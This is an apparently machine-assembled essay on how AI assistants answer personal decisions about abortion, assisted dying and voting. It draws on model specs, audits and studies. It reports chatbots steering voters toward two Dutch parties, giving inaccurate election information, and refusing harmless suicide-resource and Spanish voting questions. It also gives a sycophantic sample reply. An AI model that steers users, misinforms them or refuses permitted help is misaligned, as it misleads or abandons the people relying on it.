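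Ten answers are a very small sample, and a question about reversal is likely to get an answer about it. But the omission matters, because a 2023 review found that progesterone did not significantly raise the chance of the pregnancy continuing. Campaign for Accountability also treats progesterone as unsafe because researchers stopped a trial after three women bled heavily. Two of the three had taken a placebo, so the trial is better evidence that stopping a medication abortion halfway is dangerous than that progesterone is.

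The group suspects that the chatbots repeat anti-abortion material because there is so much of it online, including more than 500 websites of pregnancy centres that promote reversal. The conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025) found the opposite slant. It asked four chatbots what a crisis pregnancy centre is (these centres try to persuade women not to have abortions) and complained that three cited or recommended Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions. Each group chose questions it expected chatbots to answer badly, so the results don't show which way chatbots lean overall.

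The audits have become political. In October 2026, 68 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission what it was doing about AlgorithmWatch's findings and whether such chatbots might pose a "systemic risk" under EU law. According to InfoVaticana's *68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida* (2026), the Christian legal group ADF International called this censorship and argued that women would no longer see centres that could help them, including some that could help financially. The Epoch Times then asked the same four chatbots what to do about an unwanted pregnancy, and all four listed continuing it, adoption and abortion.

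### A decision that the guidance doesn't cover

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published guidance on how an assistant should answer a woman who asks whether to end her own pregnancy. Anthropic's trait about withholding opinions mentions "abortion rights", which is a policy question. In its trait about political rhetoric and propaganda, Anthropic has Claude value people's free choice in "high-stakes political questions that affect their lives". That phrase fits her situation well, but Anthropic wasn't writing about it. The closest example in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec is about a break-up, and a model that followed it would tell her that only she can decide.

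Meta's internal rules seem to come closer, but they restrict information. KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* summarises leaked documents that forbid Meta's chatbots from giving minors information "that helps a user obtain or carry out an abortion". A Meta spokesperson disputes the claims. Under such a rule, a chatbot couldn't tell the 16-year-old in the journalists' test where to find a clinic.

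### One woman's question, answered three ways

Suppose a woman writes this to an assistant:

"I'm eight weeks pregnant and I live in Cologne. I'm halfway through a nursing course, and my partner left in the spring. I grew up Catholic and I do think an embryo is a life, though not in the same way as a child who's already here. My son is four and has epilepsy, and being there for him matters more to me than anything. I don't want to do this just because I'm panicking about money. I have to decide by Friday. What should I do?"

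A good answer would first correct her deadline. Doctors date a pregnancy from the last period, so at eight weeks she has about six weeks until the legal limit. She has only about one week if she wants to use abortion pills, which German doctors normally provide up to the ninth week. She needs the counselling certificate at least three days before an abortion by either method.

A neutral survey might continue: "This is a personal decision, and people see it differently. Some believe life has full moral worth from conception, while others think its worth grows over time or put a woman's control of her body first. You could raise the child, arrange an adoption or have an abortion. It may help to think about your health, finances, beliefs and support."

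Nothing in this is wrong, but it would apply equally to any pregnant woman in Germany. Most of it is about the moral status of the embryo, though she has already said what she thinks about that, and it leaves out her son.

An assistant that helped her reason from her own values might write: "You see the embryo as a life, but your son comes first. I take that to mean you'd want a serious reason to end the pregnancy, and that his welfare could be one. Have I got that right? If so, a lot depends on what a baby would mean for him. Who looks after him when you're on a placement, and could they do more? Could you pause the course for a year? A counselling centre can work out what money you'd get. If money were no problem, would you want this baby? And if you weren't pregnant now, would you choose to have a baby next year?"

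The question about money leans towards continuing, because it sets aside one of her main worries. The question about next year leans towards abortion, because it sets aside the pregnancy she already has. Asking only one of them would steer her. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, but "fetus" may sound cold to a woman who writes "my baby", and a woman who doesn't may hear "baby" as an accusation. Using her own word is usually safest. In this answer, the assistant took "embryo" from her but introduced "this baby" itself, when it should have asked whether she would want to continue the pregnancy.

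The summary of her values could also be wrong, so the assistant asks her to check it. She may have mentioned her Catholic childhood because she feels guilty about no longer believing what she learned, in which case "you'd want a serious reason" puts a burden on her that she has been trying to get rid of.

A verdict might read: "I think you should end the pregnancy. Your son matters more to you than anything, he needs a parent with time and a steady income, and you don't think an embryo has the same claim on you as he does." But the same message also supports the opposite verdict: "I think you should continue the pregnancy. You believe this is a life, and much of the case against continuing is about money, which you've told me you don't want to base your decision on."

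Both verdicts use her own words. She has put her son above the embryo, but she hasn't said how much his care would have to suffer to justify ending what she regards as a life, and she may not know. An assistant that chooses between the verdicts has to make that judgment itself.

Advice to continue the pregnancy is compatible with any view of abortion, since someone with no objection to abortion could still think this woman should continue, but advice to have an abortion contradicts the view that abortion is always wrong. An assistant that gave it would be taking a side on a contested moral question, and many people would infer a view about the law as well. Advice to break up doesn't raise this problem, because hardly anyone thinks that leaving a boyfriend is always wrong. An assistant that avoided the problem by only ever recommending that women continue would push every undecided woman the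 same way.

An assistant's reach makes this worse. If journalists found that a popular assistant recommended abortion to 60% of the undecided women who asked, campaigners on both sides would treat that figure as the developer's position on abortion. So fairness between political camps is a fairly strong reason for an assistant to hold back its opinion here, though it is a weak one when the question is about a boyfriend.

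A frank verdict does have the advantage that the woman can see it and reject it. An assistant that only asks questions could still favor one side through the questions it chooses, just as the Amazon researchers found that models often direct their objections at one side without stating an opinion. But help with her reasoning is the better answer for this woman, because she can also correct a summary of her values, and she is better placed to spot a mistake in that summary than to judge how much unstated weight a model has given to an embryo.

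The case for holding back is weaker when a woman's own values settle the matter. Suppose another woman writes that she wants the baby and believes abortion is wrong, but has booked one because her boyfriend is threatening to leave. An assistant can tell her that she doesn't seem to want this abortion and is entitled to refuse it. Suppose a third has never wanted children, sees nothing wrong with abortion, and hesitates only because her mother insists she will regret it. The assistant can tell her that all her own reasons favor ending the pregnancy, and that most women in the Californian study did not come to think they had made the wrong decision.

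## Whether to ask for an assisted death

A woman with terminal cancer who lives where assisted dying is legal might ask an AI assistant, "How do you get help to die?" Her son might ask the same question after she has told him what she wants, and so might a man of thirty who lost his job last week and can't see a way forward. An assistant that gives all three the same answer will fail at least one of them badly. Explaining the application procedure to the man would treat his crisis as a settled plan to die, and giving the woman only the number of a crisis line would ignore a decision she may have spent months on.

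Where assisted dying is legal, the law leaves the choice to one person, as it does with abortion, though voters still disagree about the law. Researchers could ask women five years after an abortion whether they regretted it, but they can't follow up with someone who has had an assisted death. A lawful request can also sound exactly like the warning signs used in suicide prevention.

The three people aren't always easy to tell apart, even with more information. Cancer raises the risk of suicide, so a woman who qualifies for an assisted death may also be in crisis. Still, seeking an assisted death usually looks different from a suicidal crisis. In Victoria, the Australian state that includes Melbourne, an applicant has to convince two doctors and wait at least nine days between the first request and the last. That wait will fall to five days in April 2027, according to the Victorian Department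 of Health's *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying*. Someone in crisis often wants a method soon and doesn't want anybody to know.

An assistant never has to describe a method to the woman, because if the doctors approve her request, the drug comes with professional instructions. The assistant can therefore refuse to answer anyone's questions about drugs and doses and still help her with the legal process, her doubts and her family.

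### The rules each person triggers

Several rules in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec are relevant to these conversations, though none appears to mention assisted dying. OpenAI gives some of these rules more authority than others.

| Rule | Who can override it | What the model must do | Who triggers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | Nobody | Neither encourage nor enable self-harm, and urge immediate help if danger is imminent | The man in crisis, and anyone who asks for a method |
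| Illegal behaviour | Nobody | Refuse to help once the user shows an intention to break the law | The son, where helping is a crime |
| Regulated advice | The business deploying the model | Inform the user, but leave definitive medical or legal advice to a professional | The woman, and the son if he asks about the law |
| Mental health | The business or the user | Acknowledge feelings, avoid judgment and stay in the conversation | All three |

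The self-harm rule governs the man's case. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for painless ways to commit suicide, and the model is supposed to decline, express concern and give the number of a crisis line. The model must also notice risks that users don't mention. In another example, someone who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope, and a sympathetic reply that mentions hardware stores breaks the rule.

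The same rule covers the woman if a lawful assisted death counts as self-harm, but OpenAI doesn't make clear whether it does. On a broad reading, explaining how to apply would "enable" self-harm, and even a hospice that built its own assistant couldn't permit the explanation. Legislators and judges differ on whether an assisted death is suicide. Oregon's law states that a death under its terms is not. In 2023 an Australian federal court ruled that an assisted death under Victorian law is suicide for the purposes of a national offence of using the phone or internet to incite or counsel suicide.

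The narrow reading is better for an assistant. Under the broad one, the assistant would offer a suicide hotline to a patient whose two doctors had already approved her request, which wouldn't protect her from anything. But if the assistant can't tell whether it is talking to the woman or to the man, the self-harm rule should apply, because a delay of a few minutes would harm her far less than a mistake could harm him.

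Once the model has reason to treat the request as a medical matter, the rule on regulated advice applies. In OpenAI's example, the model tells a user who gets dizzy on standing up what the likely cause is and when to see a doctor, but it may not give a diagnosis. By analogy, it can tell the woman that Victoria currently requires a prognosis of six months or less for most illnesses, or twelve months or less for neurodegenerative ones, but it shouldn't tell her that she qualifies.

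The mental health rule addresses a different failure, refusing to talk. OpenAI lists "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" as a violation when a user mentions suicide, and its model should never leave such a conversation. A dying woman who wants to talk about her death has at least as good a claim to an answer. Under the same rule, the model should help people feel heard instead of concentrating on "fixing" their problem, which suits someone with an incurable illness.

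The answer for the son depends almost entirely on where he lives. In England, helping someone to die by suicide carries a sentence of up to 14 years, although prosecutors seldom charge relatives who act out of compassion. The model would have to refuse to help him plan it, but could explain the law and talk about what his mother is asking of him. In Melbourne, he can lawfully sit with her or act as the contact person who returns any unused drug. If he were a nurse, he couldn't administer the drug from April 2027, because new rules exclude family members from providing the service. OpenAI forbids the model to question users about their intentions merely to decide whether to refuse, but the model can ask him where he lives, because it can't give a useful answer without knowing.

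Political neutrality hardly matters to any of these answers. A campaigner for legalisation and a bishop who opposes it would both want the assistant to keep the man of thirty alive, describe Victorian law correctly and not help anyone break English law. Neutrality decides the answer only if one of the three asks whether assisted dying should be legal.

A model that told the woman to go ahead would be encouraging her to die based on a conversation, without having examined her. That would be wrong even in a country where everybody agreed with the law, so neutrality is not the reason for withholding a recommendation either.

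Advice to wait is safer, but it can still do harm. She has to be mentally capable of deciding throughout the process, so if an assistant keeps suggesting that she wait another month, she could lose that capacity and, with it, the option of an assisted death. The assistant can avoid this by recommending that she talk to a palliative care team while she applies.

OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, from December 2025, lists self-harm and suicide among the subjects on which the model takes extra care with teenagers. Dutch law lets some minors request euthanasia, so a dying sixteen-year-old in Utrecht could ask about a lawful option and still trigger these protections. Applying them seems right, provided that the model directs the teenager to their doctors and parents and doesn't refuse to talk.

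### Who may raise the subject

So far the user has mentioned dying first. Doctors disagree about whether they should ever do so themselves.

When Victoria legalised assisted dying in 2017, it barred health practitioners from starting a discussion about it with a patient or suggesting it, though they could answer a patient who asked. A doctor who broke the rule risked a finding of unprofessional conduct. Critics called the rule the "gag clause". Godde also uses that name in *Victoria moves to bin assisted dying 'gag' on doctors*, which reports the plan to lift the rule.

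The Victorian government introduced its bill on 14 October 2025, according to *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025*, a parliamentary research note by Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues (2025). Parliament passed the bill on 18 November, but the Victorian Department of Health's *Health practitioners information on voluntary assisted dying* states that the old law applies until the changes take effect. The ban on raising assisted dying with patients therefore remains in force until 19 April 2027. After that date, doctors, nurses, psychologists, and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health practitioners may raise it while discussing a patient's options for end-of-life care.

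Canadian guidance takes nearly the opposite approach. A model practice standard that Health Canada published in 2023, for provincial regulators to adopt or adapt, tells doctors and nurse practitioners not to assume that patients know assisted dying is legal. Clinicians who have good reason to think a patient may be eligible should find out whether assisted dying fits the patient's values and goals of care. If it does, they should mention it or send the patient to someone who will; otherwise, they shouldn't bring it up. An association of Canadian assessors and providers goes further, describing raising it with potentially eligible patients as a professional obligation.

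The case for the Victorian ban is that doctors have authority, so a patient who already feels like a burden may take "You could also consider an assisted death" as a recommendation, or as a sign that the doctor has given up. In Oregon's recent annual reports, more than 40% of people who chose an assisted death had told their doctors that they worried about being a burden. Disabled people have a particular reason for concern, because strangers already tell them, "I couldn't bear to live like that."

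Who raises assisted dying, and in what setting, also matters. In 2022 Canada's veterans department acknowledged that an employee had raised it with several veterans who had contacted the department about other things. In *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025*, a speech to the Victorian parliament, Theophanous pointed out that medical specialists and nurse practitioners differ from other health workers in experience and setting. Theophanous supports end-of-life choices, so the argument was about who should start the conversation, not against assisted dying itself.

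Supporters of the Canadian approach reply that patients can't choose an option they have never heard of. A retired lawyer will know to ask, but someone who speaks little English may not, so a ban on raising the subject disadvantages people who already get worse care. A patient who learns of the law in the last two weeks of life may also be too ill to finish the process. And a doctor who lists further chemotherapy, a hospice and care at home, but leaves out one lawful option, has made part of the choice for the patient.

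Neither side can easily count the people it worries about, because patients who never heard of the option don't appear in any record of requests, and a patient who felt pushed into it has died and can't report it. Western Australia has a sensible compromise. A doctor there may raise assisted dying only while also explaining the available treatment and palliative care, which informs the patient without presenting death as the obvious next step. The Canadian step of asking about values first adds protection, since a devout Catholic who wants every possible day with her grandchildren need never hear the suggestion.

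### When an assistant should mention it unasked

Victoria's ban applies to registered health practitioners, which an assistant isn't, so developers have to decide this for themselves.

An assistant is worse placed than a doctor in most respects. It can't check a diagnosis or see that the patient has been crying, and it may not know which country she is in. Because it talks to so many people, it would also do more harm than a doctor if it raised assisted dying too readily. But it doesn't control anyone's treatment, and a patient may find it easier to tell an assistant to drop the subject than to tell her oncologist.

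What the user has asked for should carry a lot of weight. Consider three messages from people in Melbourne who have said that they have terminal cancer:

- "The chemo has stopped working. What are all my options now?"
- "I'm exhausted, and my daughter has given up her whole life to look after me."
- "What helps with nausea at night?"

The person who wrote the first message wants a complete list of options. Leaving out assisted dying would steer them, just as leaving adoption or abortion off a list of options in pregnancy would. After listing palliative care, a hospice and clinical trials, the assistant needs only one sentence to say that assisted dying is legal in Victoria for some people and that the state runs a service that explains it.

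The same sentence would be a dreadful reply to the second message, because this person has described being a burden, and an assistant that mentioned a way to die would seem to agree. It should ask about the exhaustion and what the daughter has actually said, and perhaps suggest respite care. The third person wants to sleep, and the assistant should answer the question about nausea.

The Canadian standard helps with less clear messages, such as "I don't know what to do next." Before listing any options, an assistant can ask what matters most to the person in the time they have left. If the person says that staying in control matters most, or asks what happens if the pain gets worse, mentioning the law may be useful. If the person most wants to attend a grandchild's wedding in June, the assistant can help them get there.

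Some businesses may want something different, such as a Catholic hospice that might instruct its assistant never to discuss assisted dying. Victoria's new rules for doctors with a conscientious objection are a fair model. These doctors may decline to discuss the subject, but if a patient asks, they must say that another practitioner may be able to help and give the contact details of the state's care navigator service and the department's website. The hospice's assistant could give patients who ask the same information without speaking in favour of assisted dying.

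### Neutral on the law, frank with patients

Medical associations have had to work out how to stay neutral on the law on assisted dying while their members care for dying patients. The British Medical Association (BMA), the United Kingdom's main doctors' union and professional body, had opposed legalisation since 2006. Nearly 29,000 members replied to a survey it ran in 2020. Of these, 40% wanted the BMA to support a law allowing doctors to prescribe life-ending drugs for eligible patients to take themselves, 33% wanted it to oppose one and 21% wanted it to be neutral. At the BMA's annual meeting in September 2021, representatives voted for neutrality by 49% to 48%, with the rest abstaining.

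Neutrality meant that the BMA would neither support nor oppose a change in the law, but it still took positions on medical practice. During the debate on a bill for England and Wales, it argued that doctors should have no duty to raise assisted dying with patients, but that the law shouldn't stop them from doing so.

Individual doctors also remained free to advise patients. If a patient in Leeds asks her GP to help her die, the GP must refuse, because helping is a crime. The GP can still ask what she is afraid of, tell her that another round of chemotherapy would probably make her last weeks worse, and arrange for a hospice nurse to visit. None of this depends on whether the GP or the BMA thinks the law should change.

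Some doctors deny that an association can be neutral on this. Daniel Sulmasy, an American doctor and philosopher, and several colleagues argued in 2018 that dropping opposition amounts to declaring assisted suicide ethically acceptable. They have a point about the political effect, since campaigners for legalisation cite such votes. But a divided association can't avoid having some effect, and if it opposed the law it would speak against a large part of its membership. London's Royal College of Physicians also became neutral in 2019. It had decided beforehand to do so unless one side reached 60% in a poll, and 43% of respondents wanted it to oppose a change in the law, 32% to support one and 25% to be neutral.

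The comparison suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic could stay out of the argument about the law while its assistant spoke candidly to patients. An important difference is that people will attribute what ChatGPT tells a patient to OpenAI, whereas no one takes the opinion a GP gives a patient for the BMA's position.

Doctors' own preferences also vary, so patients as a group hear a range of opinions. In a survey reported by the BMJ Group about what doctors would want if they were dying, 72% of those who weren't religious considered euthanasia a good option, compared with 40% of those with a strong faith. GPs and most other specialists were keener on it than palliative care doctors. The researchers suspected that what is normal where doctors practise also influences their views. An assistant would give all its users the same opinion, so it has more reason than a GP to avoid saying what it would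 choose. That reason doesn't apply to telling a patient what chemotherapy is likely to do to her.

### What researchers have tested

Few studies have asked language models about assisted dying, and none seems to have tested how models advise a patient who is considering it.

The closest evidence on the law comes from *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025), which asked two small models, ChatGPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a long list of questions in four languages. One question was "Should assisted suicide be punishable by law?" Scores ran from −1 to +1, and +1 evidently means yes, because both models scored +1 in every language when asked whether the law should punish psychological harassment.

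| Language | ChatGPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | +1 | +1 |
| English | −1 | −1 |
| Spanish | −0.9 | −1 |
| French | −0.7 | −1 |

Both models favoured punishment in Japanese and opposed it in the other languages. Japan punishes assisted suicide and Spain legalised euthanasia in 2021, so the models may have picked up the prevailing law or opinion along with the language. But England and most American states punish it too, so that can't be the whole explanation. In some languages, the answers also changed when the models were given an opposing view. ChatGPT moved by 1.7 points in French, enough to take it to the other end of the scale, and Gemini moved by 1.8 in Japanese. Both models are well out of date, and a single question is weak evidence. But if newer models behave similarly, a bilingual family in Melbourne could get opposite opinions from one assistant,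 which is a good reason for it not to offer any.

The earlier study *Exploring the role of AI in classifying, analyzing, and generating case reports* used language models for research on written reports of assisted suicides, not to give advice.

The best evidence on medical decisions more broadly comes from Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They wrote 50 dilemmas in fields including palliative and critical care, and had doctors check them. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable recommendations that favoured different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times in the role of an experienced doctor, and 25 American doctors answered each once.

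The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model or doctor gave to four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's good, avoiding harm, and justice. The weights add up to 1, so equal weighting would be 0.25 each. The doctors as a group gave autonomy 0.44. Every model gave it less, from 0.31 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.06 for GPT-5.2, which gave 0.68 to the patient's good. Six of the twelve models gave autonomy less weight than any of the 25 doctors did.

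A model with these priorities might be too quick to talk a patient out of an assisted death for her own good. But the estimates of those priorities depend heavily on which values each option was labelled as serving. When other doctors relabelled the cases, the top value changed for half the models. The doctors were also a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centres.

There is stronger evidence that models give consistent recommendations even where doctors disagree. In 82% of the cases, the median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the doctors' votes. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so a patient could easily think a model was open to either option when it would nearly always recommend the same one.

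Research on suicide suggests how well models tell people in crisis from everyone else. In a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, clinicians graded 30 questions about suicide by risk. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and coded the 9,000 replies as direct or evasive. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that the chatbots followed a clear pattern on the questions with the highest and lowest risk but were much less reliable on those in between. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions but was reluctant to answer harmless ones, such as where someone with suicidal thoughts could find good resources online.

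These models might give facts about methods to a man in crisis and an evasive answer to a patient looking for a service. That is the opposite of what the people in this section need, although a direct answer isn't always dangerous and the models are more than a year old.

People may also object to an AI being involved at all. A study led by the University of Turku found that people were less willing to accept euthanasia decisions about coma patients from an AI than from a doctor, according to AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*. This is a reason not to let an AI make the decision, but it isn't a reason to stop an assistant from helping a conscious patient think, because the assistant doesn't decide anything.

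### "Would it be selfish?"

Suppose a woman in Geelong, a city in Victoria, writes this to an assistant:

"I'm 68 and my oncologist thinks I have three or four months. The cancer is in my brain now. Two doctors have approved me for assisted dying. My son says it's up to me, but my daughter cried and said I was giving up on them. I'd like to go while I still know who they are. Would it be selfish?"

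An assistant could answer that this is a very personal question on which people hold different views. That would leave her daughter's accusation unanswered when she has few conversations left in which to deal with it. It could instead tell her that she is being incredibly brave and sparing her family a terrible ordeal. This is sycophantic and dangerous, because it implies that staying alive would inflict that ordeal on them.

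A better answer might be: "From what you've told me, it isn't selfish. It would be if you didn't care what it does to your children, but you obviously do. Your daughter may be telling you how much she'll miss you. It also wouldn't be selfish to change your mind and let people look after you to the end. You can stop at any point, even once you have the drug. Does she know that you want to go while you still recognise her?"

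The answer judges only whether the choice would be selfish. A selfish person gives their own interests too much weight against other people's. A priest who believes that assisted dying is always gravely wrong could agree that this woman isn't selfish, because his objection is about the value of life, not her motives. Someone who campaigned for the Victorian law could think that another patient was being selfish, such as a father who planned to die on Friday and hadn't told his nine-year-old. So the assistant can answer her without taking a view on the law, or even on whether assisted dying is morally acceptable.

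If that father had asked, a candid assistant would have told him that his son needed time to prepare and to say goodbye. The woman has reason to trust the assistant's "no" only if it would have said "yes" or "partly" to someone else.

She may still hear "no" as permission, or as a push, so the assistant should keep the sentence about changing her mind even in a short answer. That sentence is also accurate. In Oregon about a third of the people who obtain the drug never take it, and some seem to want mainly the reassurance of having it.

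If she asks how her children will cope, the assistant can give her the evidence, which is limited and mixed. In 2003 Swarte and colleagues compared relatives and friends of Dutch cancer patients, and found fewer symptoms of traumatic grief after euthanasia than after a natural death. They thought the chance to say goodbye might explain the difference. In a smaller Swiss study from 2012, about 13% of people who had been present at an assisted suicide had post-traumatic stress disorder more than a year later. These studies can't predict how her daughter will feel, but the Dutch one gives her a reason to talk to her daughter soon, whatever she decides.

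If she asks whether it would be wrong, the assistant should be more reluctant to give its own view, because the answer depends on whether anyone may deliberately end a life. It can explain what her church teaches, if she has one, and how other people have answered the question. It can also ask which considerations matter to her.

The assistant would need to reply very differently if she had asked whether it would be selfish to stay alive when her care was using up the money she meant to leave her daughter. OpenAI's examples of indirect signs of suicidal risk include "Maybe everyone would be better off if I just went away for good", and her question comes close to that, even though two doctors have approved her request. The assistant should tell her plainly that needing care isn't selfish and that she doesn't owe her daughter an earlier death. It should ask whether anyone has made her feel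 that she does, and urge her to tell her doctors about the money before she goes any further, because they approved her request on the understanding that she was choosing freely.

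## Whom to vote for

Choosing a candidate is as personal as ending a relationship in the sense that nobody else may make the decision, and the secret ballot spares voters from having to explain it. But the choice is about public matters, such as taxes, schools, and who will write the laws on abortion and assisted dying. It also helps to decide who governs everyone, while the consequences of ending a relationship fall mostly on the person who ends it.

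If "it's my own decision" were reason enough for an assistant to tell a user whom to vote for, the assistant could endorse the same candidate to millions of people by election day without ever publishing an endorsement. Newspapers endorse candidates in print, where the other side can answer, but an assistant would do it in private conversations that nobody outside the company could count.

Even a weak influence on voters could change the result of a close election. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the research centre AP-NORC in which 10% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. If 10% of voters asked the same assistant, and it persuaded 3% of them to switch from one candidate to the other, 0.3% of all votes would change sides. The margin would move by 0.6 percentage points, because each switch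 takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Joe Biden won both Arizona and Georgia in 2020 by about half that.

### A father of two and Candidate X

In an example in the 2025 Model Spec, a father of two says that he dislikes Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him general arguments for the candidate, but it may not build a case around what he has said about himself. The answers below are illustrations:

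| Kind of answer | What the model might write | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General argument | "Supporters say X cut waiting times at the state's hospitals and balanced the budget." | Yes |
| Tailored persuasion | "You have two children, so think about what X's school plan would do for them." | No |
| Matching | "You said schools and rent matter most to you. Here is where X and her opponent stand on both." | The example doesn't cover it |

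The reason is the risk of large-scale manipulation. OpenAI prohibits using its models for targeted manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". If a campaign made the request, it could have a model tell the father that X will spend more on schools and tell his childless neighbour that X will keep school taxes down. Neither man would see the other's message, so neither could notice the contradiction.

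The father, however, is asking for himself, and he knows he is getting only one side of the argument. A canvasser at his door would soon ask about his children, and few people would object. The best defence of applying the rule to him is that a canvasser visits a few dozen homes in an evening, while millions of people use a model, which can't distinguish a father from a campaign worker testing messages for fathers. That is a reason to apply the rule even though the father gets less help.

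He would lose much more if the rule also covered matching. A voter who cares most about rent and schools and asks which candidate is closest to her on them wants the help a well-informed friend would give. If an assistant ignored her priorities, its answer would be less useful and wouldn't protect her from anything.

In matching, the assistant starts from the voter's priorities and may find that they count against any candidate, whereas in tailored persuasion it starts from a candidate and looks for something in the voter's life to use. The same fact about a school plan can appear in both, so a single sentence may not show which one the assistant is doing. The difference is whether it would also have mentioned the plan if the plan had been bad for the father's children.

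"On rent and schools, Y is closer to what you've described" is also a narrower judgment than "Vote for Y". The voter might agree with it and still vote for X because she thinks Y is dishonest, or because Y has no chance of winning.

### Matching by a published method

Voting advice applications did this kind of matching long before ChatGPT. The Dutch StemWijzer has been online since 1998. Its users respond to about 30 statements, for example that the government should raise a tax, and it compares their answers with the parties' answers. Kieskompas, another Dutch tool, places users and parties on a political map. People used the German Wahl-O-Mat more than 20 million times before the 2025 federal election.

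Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes how its Wahl-O-Mat calculates a voter's match with each party. Voters and parties can each agree, disagree or be neutral on each statement. A party gets two points when its answer is the same as the voter's, one point when only one of them is neutral, and none when they take opposite sides. Statements that voters mark as most important to them count double. The result is the party's points as a percentage of the maximum.

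Here is a made-up example with three statements, the first of which the voter has marked as important:

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the minimum wage (counts double) | Agree | Agree: 4 of 4 | Disagree: 0 of 4 |
| Build new nuclear plants | Disagree | Agree: 0 of 2 | Disagree: 2 of 2 |
| Lower the voting age to 16 | Neutral | Agree: 1 of 2 | Neutral: 2 of 2 |
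| Total | | 5 of 8 (63%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

Without the double weight, Party A would have 3 points out of 6 and Party B would have 4, so Party B would come first. The voter can see that her concern about the minimum wage determined the order, and she can change the weight if she disagrees with the result.

A published method isn't necessarily neutral, because the choice of statements and the formula both affect which parties do well. The political scientists Louwerse and Rosema recalculated StemWijzer results from the 2010 Dutch election and found that a large majority of users would have received different advice if the tool had compared them with the parties in another way.

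American charities may not campaign for candidates, and in 1978 the Internal Revenue Service applied this rule to the choice of topics in voter guides. It accepted a guide to how members of Congress had voted on a wide range of subjects, but rejected one that covered only land conservation, even though that guide endorsed nobody. An assistant that compared candidates only on immigration would have the same fault, unless the voter had asked specifically about immigration.

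Publishing the method lets people challenge it. In 2019 Volt, a small party, complained that the Wahl-O-Mat let users compare only eight parties at a time, and a court in Cologne stopped the site days before the European election. The site came back within the week, after the two sides settled. A party that suspected ChatGPT of putting it at a similar disadvantage would first have to work out how ChatGPT was treating the parties.

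### Chatbots as voting aids

Before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested four well-known chatbots as voting aids by comparing them with StemWijzer and Kieskompas (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025, *AP warns*). The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked, and one chatbot did so in over 80%.

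The two parties were the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the authority said these two "hoovered up" voters who preferred any right-wing or left-wing party. The chatbots hardly ever recommended several other parties. They almost never suggested the Christian democratic CDA, even to voters whose positions matched the party's perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025). They also rarely suggested D66, a liberal party that went on to win the most votes.

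The chatbots favoured one party on the left and one on the right, so a test for even-handedness between the two sides could have missed the bias. Voters whose best match was a smaller or more moderate party lost out.

These chatbots had the voters' views and still directed most people to the same two parties. This also weakens the defence that an assistant giving personal voting advice would only be telling each voter what follows from her own views. Supposedly individual advice can come close to a mass endorsement, and a single user has no way to notice. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy head, warned against chatbots because "their operation is unclear and difficult to verify" (The Jakarta Post, 2025).

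The test is a year old, and newer models may match voters better. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have sent voters to an internet search instead, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. He would still prefer tools that rely on a curated and verified database of candidates' positions, as voting advice applications do. He also thought that current tools probably benefit the more vocal candidates. If so, that might help explain why the Dutch chatbots favoured two prominent parties.

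American voters had a chance to use the newer tools in the midterm elections of November 2026, but surveys disagree about how many did:

| Survey | What it counted | Share of US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC, 2,140 adults, September | Had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| AP-NORC, same poll | Had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for | 10% |
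| Pew Research Center, 5,273 adults, October | Were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| National Conference on Citizenship | Had used AI to look up election information | About 40% |

The Pew figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). It is probably lower than AP-NORC's partly because AP-NORC also counted people who only planned to use AI. The last survey apparently asked about election information in general. All of the surveys are consistent with the view that many more people want facts from an assistant than want a recommendation.

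The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) examined more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products on 63 close races for *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to these questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

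The group also found that 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A chatbot that won't tell a Spanish speaker where to vote is not neutral, because it helps some citizens take part and not others.

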